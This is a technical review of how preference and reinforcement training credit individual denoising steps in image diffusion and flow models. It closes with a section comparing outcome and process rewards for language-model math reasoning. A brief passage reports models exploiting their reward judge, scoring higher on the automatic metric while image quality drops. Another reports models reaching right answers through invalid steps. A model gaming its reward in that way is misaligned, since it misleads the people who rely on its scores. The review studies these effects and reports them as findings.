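Wallace and colleagues' derivation starts from a preference between whole trajectories and doesn't require each step of the preferred one to be better. To get a loss for single noise levels, they moved the average over steps outside the logarithm, which by Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound on the original loss. The two are equal only if the preferred picture has the same lead at every noise level, so lowering the bound favors an even lead. Liu and colleagues consider the assumption that the preference is constant across steps a key limitation of this approach.

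The fresh noise is a separate weakness. In *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that random noise gives a poor estimate of the model's real denoising path and makes training inefficient. They instead run the denoising process backwards from the finished picture to estimate the states that led to it.

A test by Kang and colleagues shows that training with the loss can improve a model's pictures without teaching it to rank new pairs by $r_t$. They computed $r_t$ for 5,000 held-out pairs using a publicly released Diffusion-DPO model, and it was higher for the preferred picture in only 48% of them, no better than guessing. Yet the model's pictures beat those of the original model about 67% of the time, averaged over five automatic scores.

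### One finished picture is a sample

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, argue that a final image is weak evidence about the quality of the noisy images that preceded it. A noisy image can lead to many different final images, and its value is their average score. This average is the Q-function's value for the update that produced the noisy image.

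D3PO uses only one completion of each noisy image. Suppose completions of noisy image A score 6.0 on average and completions of B score 5.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the model completes each image once, B's completion will score higher about 39% of the time, and training will then rank the two noisy images wrongly. Near the end of denoising, completions of the same noisy image differ less. With the same averages and a standard deviation of 0.05, the ranking would be wrong only about 0.2% of the time.

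Ren and colleagues also showed pairs of real noisy images whose estimated order conflicted with the order of the finished images. These examples refute the claim that a final preference always holds at every intermediate state, but they don't establish how often it fails.

### Updates that start from different states

Their other objection concerns the direction of training. Each update is a random draw around a centre $\mu_\theta(x_t)$ that the network predicts. Making an update more probable means moving the centre towards the state that the model drew. For one pair, with $\sigma_t$ as the width of the draw and $f_t$ as a positive weight, the gradient of the D3PO loss is

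$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_t=-\frac{f_t}{\sigma_t^2}\Big[\nabla\mu_\theta(x_t^w)^{\top}\big(x_{t-1}^w-\mu_\theta(x_t^w)\big)-\nabla\mu_\theta(x_t^l)^{\top}\big(x_{t-1}^l-\mu_\theta(x_t^l)\big)\Big].$$

If a change in the parameters affects both centres in nearly the same way, training pushes them both in the direction

$$\big(x_{t-1}^w-x_{t-1}^l\big)+\big(\mu_\theta(x_t^l)-\mu_\theta(x_t^w)\big).$$

The first bracket points from the rejected sample to the preferred one, while the second points from the centre of the preferred trajectory towards the centre of the rejected one. When the trajectories are far apart, the second can outweigh the first.

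For example, suppose an image consists of a single number. In the preferred trajectory, the model's distribution is centred on 5 and it draws 4.8. In the rejected one, the distribution is centred on 3 and it draws 3.1. The preferred sample is 1.7 above the rejected sample, but the preferred centre is 2 above the rejected centre. Training therefore pushes both centres down by an amount proportional to the difference, 0.3, which is the direction from the preferred sample to the rejected one.

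Ren and colleagues conclude that the second bracket seriously weakens the training, but the example allows a milder reading. The draws differ from their centres by −0.2 and +0.1, and the difference between these deviations is the same −0.3. When the model trains on its own fresh samples, the distance between the two trajectories always cancels out and only the random parts remain, so there is no steady pull towards rejected pictures.

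In the example, if higher numbers lead to better pictures, the preferred trajectory was already ahead, and its latest update set it back slightly. Uniform credit rewarded that update because of the earlier lead. In other pairs, upward draws will help produce the winner, and under the averaging conditions described earlier, they will outweigh such cases. The objection is therefore again largely about misattributed credit, which makes learning slower and noisier.

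### Branching from the same state

Ren and colleagues' remedy, TailorPO, addresses both problems. At each step, the model draws two candidates for $x_{t-1}$ from the same $x_t$, so neither starts with an advantage. A reward model ranks them, and the better candidate becomes the starting point for the next step. Because both draws share one centre, the direction of training is $x_{t-1}^w-x_{t-1}^l$, from the worse candidate to the better one.

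Reward models can't score noisy images reliably, so TailorPO scores a forecast of the finished picture, which the network can produce from any noisy image in a single pass. Ren and colleagues compared the scores of these forecasts with the average score of 100 actual completions. In the original model, the attractiveness scores were off by 5.5% on average with 12 of the 20 denoising steps left, and by 1.3% with four left. For file size, the errors were 22.6% and 3.9%. They point out that training only needs the correct order of the two candidates, so an error that affects both equally does no harm. But they don't report how large the errors were with 20 and 16 steps left, and TailorPO also trains on those states.

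They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 10,000 samples with each method, using prompts about common animals:

| Model | Attractiveness | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.79 | 0.65 | 20.20 |
| D3PO | 6.46 | 0.95 | 20.40 |
| TailorPO | 6.66 | 1.20 | 20.34 |
| TailorPO with guidance | 6.96 | 1.26 | 20.68 |

PickScore, like ImageReward, predicts which picture people will prefer. The guided version uses the reward model's gradient to improve the preferred candidate before training on it, so its extra gain doesn't come from better credit alone. On 500 prompts that were more complex and that the models hadn't trained on, plain TailorPO's lead over D3PO shrank to 6.26 against 6.14 for attractiveness, and both scored 0.11 on ImageReward.

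A further experiment separated the effects of the method's parts. Ranking the noisy images directly, without branching from a shared starting state, gave an attractiveness score of 6.40, about the same as D3PO's 6.46 in the main test. Adding the shared state raised it to 6.69. The main test averaged three runs and this one used a single random seed, so small differences between them mean little. The results suggest that better rankings helped little until the candidates started from the same state.

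### Ranking a state and crediting a step

These results make sense once we distinguish the quality of a state from the contribution of the step that led to it. Suppose we knew the expected score at several points on two trajectories:

| | Preferred trajectory | Rejected trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| After 5 updates | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| After 15 updates | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Finished picture | 6.4 | 5.6 |

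After 15 updates, the preferred trajectory has a much better state than the other, and the final verdict ranks the two states correctly. But the last five updates lowered the preferred trajectory's score by 0.1 and raised the other's by 0.2. The verdict is reliable for late states because they nearly determine the finished image. It can still be wrong about late steps, which may have contributed little to the preference or even worked against it.

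D3PO's assumption can hold for the Q-function and fail for the advantage, because the Q-function includes everything the earlier steps achieved. At the first denoising step, both trajectories have the same value, so comparing their Q-values gives the same result as comparing their advantages. However, a single verdict is least reliable at that step.

The mathematics of D3PO blurs the same distinction. Yang and colleagues equate $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with the Q-function. The exact solution also subtracts a term that depends on the current state and works much like its value:

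$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-\beta\log Z(s).$$

The log-ratio therefore behaves like an advantage. The extra term cancels only when the two steps being compared start from the same state, as in ordinary DPO. Otherwise it remains, and the loss uses a label for which state is better to train a measure of which step is better.

### Judging candidates at each step

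*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compares two images generated for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The preferred image has the better layout, but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body. The rejected image has better details. Early denoising steps mostly determine the layout and late steps mostly determine the details, so crediting every step behind the preferred image also rewards the steps that spoiled the leg.

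The SPO method branches from a shared state, as TailorPO later did. The image model draws several candidates for the next noisy image, a step-aware preference model scores them, and training uses the best and worst as a pair. SPO then continues from a randomly chosen candidate. Because the candidates have nearly the same layout, the preference model mostly compares their details.

The judge was also trained on labels copied from finished images. Liang and colleagues took pairs of images with human preferences, added the same noise to both, and assumed that the preferred one remained better. This assumption is weaker than D3PO's because it concerns only which of two noisy images is better and gives no credit to the updates that produced them. But heavy noise can hide the details that decided the preference, so SPO branches only after the noise has fallen below a threshold.

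On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, SPO raised the attractiveness score from 5.95 to 6.36, compared with 6.02 for Diffusion-DPO. On ImageReward, the original model scored 0.54, Diffusion-DPO 0.94 and SPO 1.08. Credit assignment is not the only difference between the two methods, since SPO trained on new pictures from the model itself while Diffusion-DPO used a fixed collection. SPO's judge also started out as PickScore, which gives SPO an advantage when PickScore is the measure.

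An earlier version of the work, *Step-aware Preference Optimization*, argued more generally that labels should reflect each step's contribution. The later paper limits its claim to aesthetics and acknowledges that SPO does little to improve how well the picture matches the prompt. On SDXL, a single denoising step changed the image too little for the judge to compare the candidates clearly, so Liang and colleagues ran each one for several steps before scoring it. SPO also needs randomness in the denoising steps, which basic flow models lack, although online reinforcement learning for those models adds it.

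### Early, middle or late steps

Other researchers keep the single verdict and change how much each step counts. Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*, argue that people first check whether a picture has the right shapes and matches the prompt, and only then look at details. Early updates determine the outline, so they should count more. If $k$ counts updates from the start, the quality of a trajectory is

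$$e(\tau)=\sum_k\gamma^k\,r(s_k,a_k),\qquad 0\le\gamma\le1.$$

With $\gamma=1$, all updates count equally, as in ordinary DPO. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 20 updates, the first five get 47% of the total weight instead of 25%, and the last counts about 14% as much as the first. These weights are based on a hypothesis about images and aren't learned from the verdicts during training.

In *Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) derive weights that favor the middle denoising steps. Their method, DDE, picks a noise level and estimates how the steps before and after it connect to the finished picture. It approximates the earlier steps with the known formula for adding noise, plus a correction, and replaces the later steps with a single jump to a predicted picture. The correction grows towards the end of denoising, and the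 coefficients of the jump are largest near the beginning. Large values of either push the loss into a flat region where the gradient is small, so training is weaker at both ends than in the middle.

Shi and colleagues compared the three schemes on SDXL:

| Score | Original | Equal weights | More weight on early steps | DDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3.664 | 3.699 | 3.677 | 3.715 |
| HPS | 2.803 | 2.806 | 2.742 | 2.831 |
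| PickScore | 2.154 | 2.191 | 2.136 | 2.224 |

HPS is another model of human preferences. Favoring early steps did worse than equal weights on all three scores, and worse than no training on two of them. On the smaller Stable Diffusion v1.5, it did slightly better than equal weights on CLIP and HPS and worse on PickScore. DDE did best on both models, but it changes the loss as well as the weights.

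They also trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 only on steps 200 to 700 out of 1,000. The CLIP score was 0.332, against 0.331 for training on all steps and 0.320 for the original model. Training on the middle half was therefore enough to match training on all steps, but a difference of 0.001 doesn't show that training on the other steps did harm. To show that the middle matters most, they would also have to train on only the first half and only the last half, and get lower scores from both.

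Kang and colleagues tested early weighting separately. Drawing more training examples from early steps lowered Diffusion-DPO's average win rate against the original model from 69.4% to 67.8%. When they also updated the reference model during training, the same change made almost no difference (76.8% without it and 77.0% with it). Also enlarging the training signal at early steps raised the rate to 78.8%. They favored early steps because the measured reward $r_t$ is small there, so the model learns little from them. That reason concerns the strength of the training signal and doesn't show which steps caused the preference.

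Two other papers disagree about SPO's weighting. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a diffusion model as the judge because it can already interpret noisy images. The paper trains on noise levels up to 950 out of 1,000, whereas SPO stops at 750, and finds that the noisiest examples are crucial. *A Gradient Guidance Perspective on Stepwise Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* criticizes SPO for giving too little weight to later steps.

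These findings are easier to reconcile if the weights serve different purposes. Early steps may affect the picture more than late steps but have less reliable labels. The best weights also depend on whether the aim is a better layout or finer details, and on how strongly the loss already trains each noise level, so one schedule may not suit every model and preference.

### Why equal credit can still work

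The shared starting noise gives D3PO a better foundation than its stated assumption does. If the person prefers the picture with the higher score, the value of the starting point cancels, and

$$R(\tau^w)-R(\tau^l)=\sum_t\big(A_t^w-A_t^l\big)>0.$$

Both pictures started from the same noise, so the updates in the preferred trajectory were better in total. If the pictures had started from different noise, one might have been preferred only because its starting noise was better.

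Suppose all 20 updates matter equally and independently, and the differences between counterparts follow a bell curve centred on zero. An update in the preferred trajectory is then better than its counterpart with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{20}}\approx0.57.$$

All 20 updates are better in only about one pair in 500,000, so the assumption as Yang and colleagues worded it is almost never true in this example. But the labels are right slightly more often than wrong, and thousands of pairs can together provide a useful signal. If one update accounts for half of the variation in the outcome, its label is right 75% of the time, and the labels of the others about 55%. Giving that update more weight would make learning more efficient, provided the developer knew which one it was.

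Results in practice support this defense. In Ren and colleagues' test, D3PO achieved 77% of plain TailorPO's gain in attractiveness and 55% of its gain on ImageReward. Liu and colleagues report that Diffusion-DPO's approach became the basis for strong open models such as Stable Diffusion 3.

Uniform credit also requires judging only the finished image. TailorPO and SPO rely on a model that can score forecasts or noisy images, and errors in that model become errors in the step labels. D3PO can learn directly from people's judgments of finished images. That made it useful for tackling deformed hands, which Yang and colleagues had no reliable way to judge automatically, even in finished images.

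## What is gained by crediting denoising steps separately?

Crediting each denoising step separately usually lets an image model learn in fewer training rounds, and it often raises the final scores a little. But many of the studies that found this also changed the noise or the reward, and they measured success with automatic scores.

These studies build on *Flow-GRPO* (2025) and *DanceGRPO* (2025), which both brought GRPO from language models to image generators in the same month. The model makes a group of pictures for each prompt, commonly 24, and an automatic judge scores the finished pictures. The judge is often a model of human preferences, such as PickScore or HPS, but can also be a program that counts objects or reads text in the picture. GRPO then works as it does for text, and *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that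 every denoising step gets the same credit.

Giving every denoising step the same credit already works well. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), Flow-GRPO, which does this, raised accuracy from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark that checks the number, colors and positions of objects. Accuracy in rendering written text rose from 59% to 92%.

### Why the sampler needs noise

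GRPO needs random steps to compare, and a basic flow model has none, because its starting noise fixes the whole path. Different starting noise does lead to different scores, but the model doesn't choose its starting noise. Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh noise at each step:

$$x_{t-\Delta}=x_t-\Big[v+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat x_1\Big]\Delta+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\;\epsilon.$$

Time $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), and $\Delta$ is the length of a step. The network predicts the direction $v$, which also yields $\hat x_1$, an estimate of the noise in the current image. The fresh noise is $\epsilon$, and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The term with $\hat x_1$ removes extra noise to offset what the last term adds. If the steps are small enough, images at each noise level are distributed as they would be without the fresh noise, so developers can stop adding it after training.

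With only ten steps, the match is imperfect. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) found in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* that this sampler leaves visible noise in the images. The noise makes the scores less reliable because reward models are trained on clean images.

### Layout first, texture last

Savani and colleagues also explain why different steps do different work. Any picture is a sum of patterns with different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies form the broad areas of light and color, and high frequencies form edges and texture. In natural images, the power at frequency $k$ falls off as $1/|k|^\alpha$, while random noise has equal power at all frequencies. An image at time $t$ mixes a share $1-t$ of the picture with a share $t$ of noise, so the ratio of signal to noise is

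$$\text{SNR}_t(k)=\left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2\frac{1}{|k|^\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha=2$, for example, the signal matches the noise when $t=1/(1+k)$, which is 0.5 for a pattern of frequency 1 and 0.1 for one of frequency 9. In a process of ten equal steps, the broad pattern emerges after five steps and the fine one only after nine. Early steps therefore settle the layout, and late steps fill in the texture. The formula is only approximate for models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, which denoise a compressed version of the picture.

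In *TempFlow-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how much each step affects the score. They added noise at one step at a time, made 24 pictures for each of 200 prompts, and recorded how much the PickScores varied. The variation was greatest for the first few steps and almost zero for the last few. However, the sampler also adds the most noise early on, and the variation closely followed the amount of noise. The measurement therefore combines a step's importance with the amount of noise added there.

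Under uniform credit, a late step gets credit or blame for a layout that it could hardly change, which adds noise to the training.

### Crediting a step with the change in score

To measure what a step contributed, training needs a score before and after it. Like TailorPO, the method of Savani and colleagues scores a forecast of the finished picture from each intermediate state. The quickest forecast is a single jump:

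$$\hat x_0(t)=x_t-t\,v.$$

A one-step prediction of the clean image estimates the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, so it tends to look blurred early in denoising. Savani and colleagues normally use five small steps without added noise, which give a sharper prediction.

Now number the states from $T$ (the starting noise) down to 0 (the finished picture), and let $r_t$ be the score of the forecast from state $t$. The *gain* of the step from state $t$ to state $t-1$ is

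$$g_t=r_{t-1}-r_t,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t=r_0-r_T.$$

The intermediate scores cancel, as the values did in the three-line solution, and only the total improvement remains. All pictures in a group start from the same noise and share the same $r_T$, so the picture with the largest total improvement also has the highest final score.

Suppose a model draws "a red ball on a table" in four steps. The first step turns the ball blue, and the second corrects the color. The final image scores 0.85 and the group average is 0.65, so uniform credit gives every step 0.85 − 0.65 = +0.20, before any rescaling.

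| State | Forecast score | Gain | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 0.50 | | |
| After step 1: the ball turns blue | 0.30 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| After step 2: the ball is red again | 0.70 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| After step 3: the table takes shape | 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| After step 4: the texture is sharper | 0.85 | +0.05 | +0.20 |

The gains add up to 0.35, which is 0.85 − 0.50. Uniform credit rewards the mistake as much as its repair, while crediting each step with its own gain penalizes the mistake.

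Savani and colleagues then subtract the average gain over all steps and pictures in the group. Here that average is (0.65 − 0.50)/4, or 0.0375, which leaves credits of about −0.24, +0.36, +0.06 and +0.01. They divide all the credits by the same standard deviation, so the large early gains keep their greater weight. When they instead normalized each step separately, learning was slower but reached a similar reward.

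If each forecast's score equaled the true value of its state, the gain would be the step's advantage. But a single forecast can score higher or lower than the average completion, particularly when small changes in a picture greatly affect its score.

### Five sources of step credit

*DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also uses gains, but it runs all the remaining steps without added noise before scoring a state. This takes more compute than a short forecast and produces an image closer to those the reward model was trained on. The method normalizes the gains separately at each step.

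TempFlow-GRPO, from He and colleagues, needs no intermediate scores. The model runs without added noise up to a chosen step, adds different random noise there to create several branches, and completes each branch without further noise. Branches from the same starting noise differ only because of the noise added at that step, so the difference in their final scores measures the effect of that noise. The method also gives more weight to steps where the sampler adds more noise.

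*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same gains as DenseGRPO but treats some steps as turning points. A step is a turning point if the score had been moving against the trajectory's overall trend and the step reverses that movement. Its reward is the entire change in score from there to the end. In the example above, step 2 is a turning point, so its reward would be 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55 instead of 0.40. Likewise, a step that starts a lasting decline can get a larger penalty.

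*Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models* (Khan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network, DeFlowCritic, to score noisy states directly. The network is built on the image generator and trained on about 5,000 pictures, each paired with a correct prompt and several altered ones, such as a prompt that names the wrong color. A step's credit is the score of the state it leads to, relative to the scores of the other pictures in the group at the same point. This credit includes what the earlier steps achieved, which a gain subtracts.

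### The size of the improvement

All the results below use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow model with 2.5 billion parameters. GenEval2 is a newer test of composition, and HPSv3 predicts human preferences.

| Study and measure | Before training | Uniform credit | Step credit | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savani and colleagues, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 8 A100 GPUs |
| Deng and colleagues, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 16 A100 GPUs |
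| Deng and colleagues, PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 24.64 | 16 A100 GPUs |
| He and colleagues, GenEval after 3,800 updates | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.97 | About 4.5 times the usual sampling |
| Tong and colleagues, PickScore | 21.44 | 24.02 | 24.73 | 32 H20 GPUs |
| Khan and colleagues, GenEval2 | 18.10 | 22.70 | 21.44 | About 90 H100 GPU-hours |
| Khan and colleagues, HPSv3 | 6.66 | 4.45 | 8.07 | About 90 H100 GPU-hours |

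Much of the benefit is faster training. In the comparison by He and colleagues, Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 on GenEval after 5,600 updates, so more training closed most of its gap to TempFlow-GRPO. Savani and colleagues trained on PickScore and used GenEval only as a check. Their 0.71 came from training with guidance, a technique that makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Without guidance, both kinds of credit ended at 0.60.

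In a longer run that trained on GenEval itself, Savani and colleagues reached 0.87, compared with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. Uniform credit can do better than 0.72, since it reached 0.95 in two of the other studies. Baselines also vary with the set-up. Flow-GRPO's PickScore was 23.31 in the comparison by Deng and colleagues and 24.02 when Tong and colleagues ran it themselves. The difference of 0.71 is as large as the improvement from their own method.

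Each update takes longer with step credit. Savani and colleagues needed 1.8 to 3.8 times as long to generate and score the pictures for one update, depending on the reward model. But they needed only a third to a half as many updates, and report that total time fell by 20% to 40%. Tong and colleagues also found that their method did better when both methods had the same amount of time. At higher resolution, TempFlow-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's final score in 33% to 50% of the training time Flow-GRPO needed.

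Savani and colleagues also report that step credit made training more stable. When the reward mostly measured whether the model rendered text correctly, Flow-GRPO collapsed after about 500 updates, while their method kept improving. Uniform credit doesn't always lead to collapse, since Tong and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO to 95.8% accuracy on a similar task.

### Credit or something else?

Most of these methods change more than the credit.

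Savani and colleagues introduced a sampler that produces cleaner pictures. It substantially improved both methods, and step credit remained ahead when both used it. Their main comparison used the original sampler, so the new one can't explain step credit's advantage there. But the shared starting noise within each group may also have contributed to that advantage, because it removes one source of variation in the scores. In He and colleagues' tests, grouping pictures by starting noise raised GenEval scores by about 2 percentage points.

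Scoring each step separately showed Deng and colleagues which step had too much noise, which a single score for the finished picture would not have revealed. With the usual noise settings, the sampler added so much noise at one late step that almost any draw lowered the picture's score. They reduced the noise at steps where gains and losses were unbalanced and raised it elsewhere. DenseGRPO still beat Flow-GRPO with the usual settings, but by less, so its 24.64 reflects both the step-by-step credit and the new noise settings.

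**The weight of each step.** The largest part of TempFlow-GRPO's improvement came from weighting steps by their noise. After 1,200 updates, this raised GenEval from 0.82 to 0.92, while branching added about 0.05. The weighting doesn't measure what any step contributed. In Flow-GRPO's sampler, when the steps are equally long, a given amount of credit pushes a step in proportion to $\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$. This is 3 for a late step at $t=0.1$ and 0.33 for an early one at $t=0.9$, so the same credit pushes the late step nine times as hard. Late steps barely affect the score, and their strong pushes mostly add randomness to the update. Developers can therefore correct much of the imbalance by weighting the steps, while still copying one score to all of them.

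Khan and colleagues replaced the GenEval score with their critic's score, so their comparison changes the reward itself as well as when it is given. They report training ten times as fast as standard Flow-GRPO, but a faster version of Flow-GRPO without the critic took the same time. Both their method and this faster version dropped guidance and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Among pictures that all matched their prompts, the critic gave an average of 0.97 to those from the generator that supplied its training pictures and 0.82 to those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. This preference may explain the higher HPSv3 score. To isolate the effect of step credit, one could score only the last state with the critic and copy that score to all steps.

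Tong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for branching. When they ran it without TempFlow-GRPO's other changes, branching raised PickScore from 24.02 to 24.45. Their own method reached 24.73, but their main comparison doesn't include a version that uses gains without turning points, so we can't tell how much the turning points added.

### When the forecast is poor

The accuracy of a step's gain depends on the two forecasts used to compute it. Deng and colleagues found that forecasts made in a single jump gave worse results than uniform credit. Forecasts made in two steps gave better results, and completing all the remaining steps worked best. Twenty updates took 11 GPU-hours with a single jump, 13 with two steps and 19 with full completion, but full completion still did best given the same total time.

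In their main text, Savani and colleagues describe forecasts with one to three steps as too noisy, but in their appendix they report similar learning with two, five and eight steps.

Scoring the noisy image itself is harder still. Khan and colleagues asked the vision-language model Qwen-3-VL to pick the correct prompt for a noisy image from among several altered ones. It succeeded 58% of the time at a moderate noise level and 5% at a high one. Training the model on noisy images raised these figures to 92% and 67%, and DeFlowCritic reached 97% and 91%. Even so, Khan and colleagues partly denoise the earliest states before the critic scores them. Without this step, the GenEval2 score fell from 21.44 to 20.41.

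Deng and colleagues defend their forecasts by showing that the scores stay close to the final score and rank the pictures in the same order throughout. This support is weaker than it seems, because a gain is a small difference between two scores. If each forecast has an independent error of 0.05, the error in the gain is about 0.07, which is larger than the gain of the last step in the example. An overestimated state gives too much credit to the step before it and too little to the step after it, so the errors cancel in the total, but the individual credits can still be wrong.

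### Steps that pay off later

A step may lower the forecast but lead to a better picture. An unusual layout, for instance, might look wrong until later steps add the details that make sense of it. The gain misses this later benefit only when the forecast doesn't account for it, because a forecast that gave each state's true value would already include it.

One remedy is to add up all the gains from a step to the end, which leaves the final score minus the forecast before the step:

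$$g_t+g_{t-1}+\dots+g_1=r_0-r_t.$$

If each step's credit is the outcome verdict minus a baseline $r_t$ for its state, an error in $r_t$ doesn't bias the average update, but the credit also reflects chance in all the later steps. Immediate gains are less noisy but can be biased, so the better choice depends on how well $r_t$ forecasts the outcome.

Savani and colleagues tried a compromise that discounts later gains by 5% per step, but it didn't do significantly better than counting immediate gains alone. Tong and colleagues use the full sum only at turning points. They identify these partly from the final score, so the guarantee against bias doesn't apply to their method.

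Savani and colleagues also cite a theorem that maximizing immediate gains is nearly optimal if no step lowers the score and later gains shrink in a regular way. They did not verify these conditions for their reward models, and some steps in their own example trajectories lower the score. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect that maximizing immediate gains is nearly optimal in their case.

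### Higher scores and human judgment

More precise credit also makes it easier for a model to exploit its judge's flaws, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. When they trained on GenEval, DenseGRPO beat Flow-GRPO by 0.97 to 0.95 but scored lower on image quality (3.83 against 4.01). Their examples include pictures with the right number of objects and visibly worse quality. When they trained on PickScore, both PickScore and predicted attractiveness improved, the latter from 5.92 to 6.35, but image quality again fell, from 4.22 to 4.06.

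The choice of reward can matter far more than how training divides the credit. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) gave each finished picture a single score based on how much the prompt helped the model to remove noise from it, and GenEval rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.71. When the reward instead went to pictures that the model could easily denoise, with or without help from the prompt, the model learned to make simpler pictures and GenEval fell to 0.47. Credit was uniform in both cases, and the gap between them is much larger than any difference in final GenEval scores between step credit and well-trained uniform credit.

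None of the five step-credit studies uses human ratings to compare step credit with uniform credit. Savani, Tong and their colleagues show example pictures, and Deng and colleagues state that their research involved no human subjects. Khan and colleagues relied on people to check the critic's training pictures, which removed 25% to 30% of them, but measured the results with automatic scores. PickScore and HPSv3 predict human preferences, but a model trained to raise such a score can produce pictures for which the prediction no longer holds. It therefore remains untested whether people would prefer the pictures from step credit.

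## Does a right answer show that the reasoning behind it was right?

A right answer does not show that the reasoning was right, because language models often reach right answers through invalid steps. How often this happens depends heavily on the model, the problems and how strict the graders are. A wrong answer is also weak evidence that any particular step is wrong, because many failed solutions are correct until near the end.

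### Two kinds of error

Both kinds of misattributed credit occur in reasoning. Training can reward a faulty step in a solution with the right answer, which researchers call a *false positive*, or penalize the sound steps in a failed solution. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give examples of both from their own models:

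| | Right answer, faulty step | Wrong answer, mostly sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use every two days? | A bird flies south for 10 hours at 30 mph, north for 2 hours at 18 mph and south for 5 hours at 22 mph. How far apart are its two homes? |
| Model's steps | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. "There are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12. | 10 × 30 = 300 miles south. 2 × 18 = 36 miles north. 5 × 22 = 110 miles south. 300 + 36 + 110 = 446. |
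| Answer | 12, which is right | 446, but the right answer is 374 |
| Effect of uniform credit | Reward for a nonsensical second line | Blame for three correct lines |

A step can have a positive advantage without being valid. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes. This gives the right answer, 1/4, so the step helps on this problem, but the method is invalid and would turn 13/36 into 1/6. A valid step can also lower the chance of success by leading to a dead end. Training on outcomes favors steps that lead to right answers, so it teaches valid reasoning only to the extent that those steps are valid.

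### A verifier that learns from copied verdicts

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) applied uniform credit almost literally. The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level problems that take two to eight steps to solve. A language model generated 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a *verifier*, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct. One version made a single prediction at the end of the solution, while the other predicted the final verdict after every token, so every token in a solution had the same label.

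The verifier that made a prediction at every token learned more slowly at first but did better in the end. It was still improving late in training, when the other verifier had begun to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting the verdict at every token encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorizing right answers.

Copying the outcome's label to every step is easy to defend here, because a verifier that predicts the copied labels well has learned how likely each partial solution is to end in a right answer.

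For each new problem, the model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one with the highest score. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. But performance fell when the verifier had more than 400 solutions to choose from, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

### Similar accuracy, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome feedback with process feedback on GSM8K, both starting from the same language model with 70 billion parameters. For outcome feedback, the model generated 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with right answers, and repeated the cycle. For process feedback, it trained on complete solutions written by people. Human raters then checked 200 solutions with right answers from each trained model for faulty steps.

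| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcomes only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, then outcomes | Most common answer | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Outcomes only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
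| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two models were almost equally accurate, but the one trained on outcomes reached more of its right answers through faulty steps. The size of this difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both raters had to find a fault and rise to 31.7% if one was enough. Under the same two rules, the 11.4% would become 4.8% and 18.0%.

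The outcome reward model was trained on the final verdict, copied to every step. Yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the copied labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they trained the policy on solutions this reward model preferred, instead of on every solution with a right answer, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Adding human step labels brought no further improvement (last two rows).

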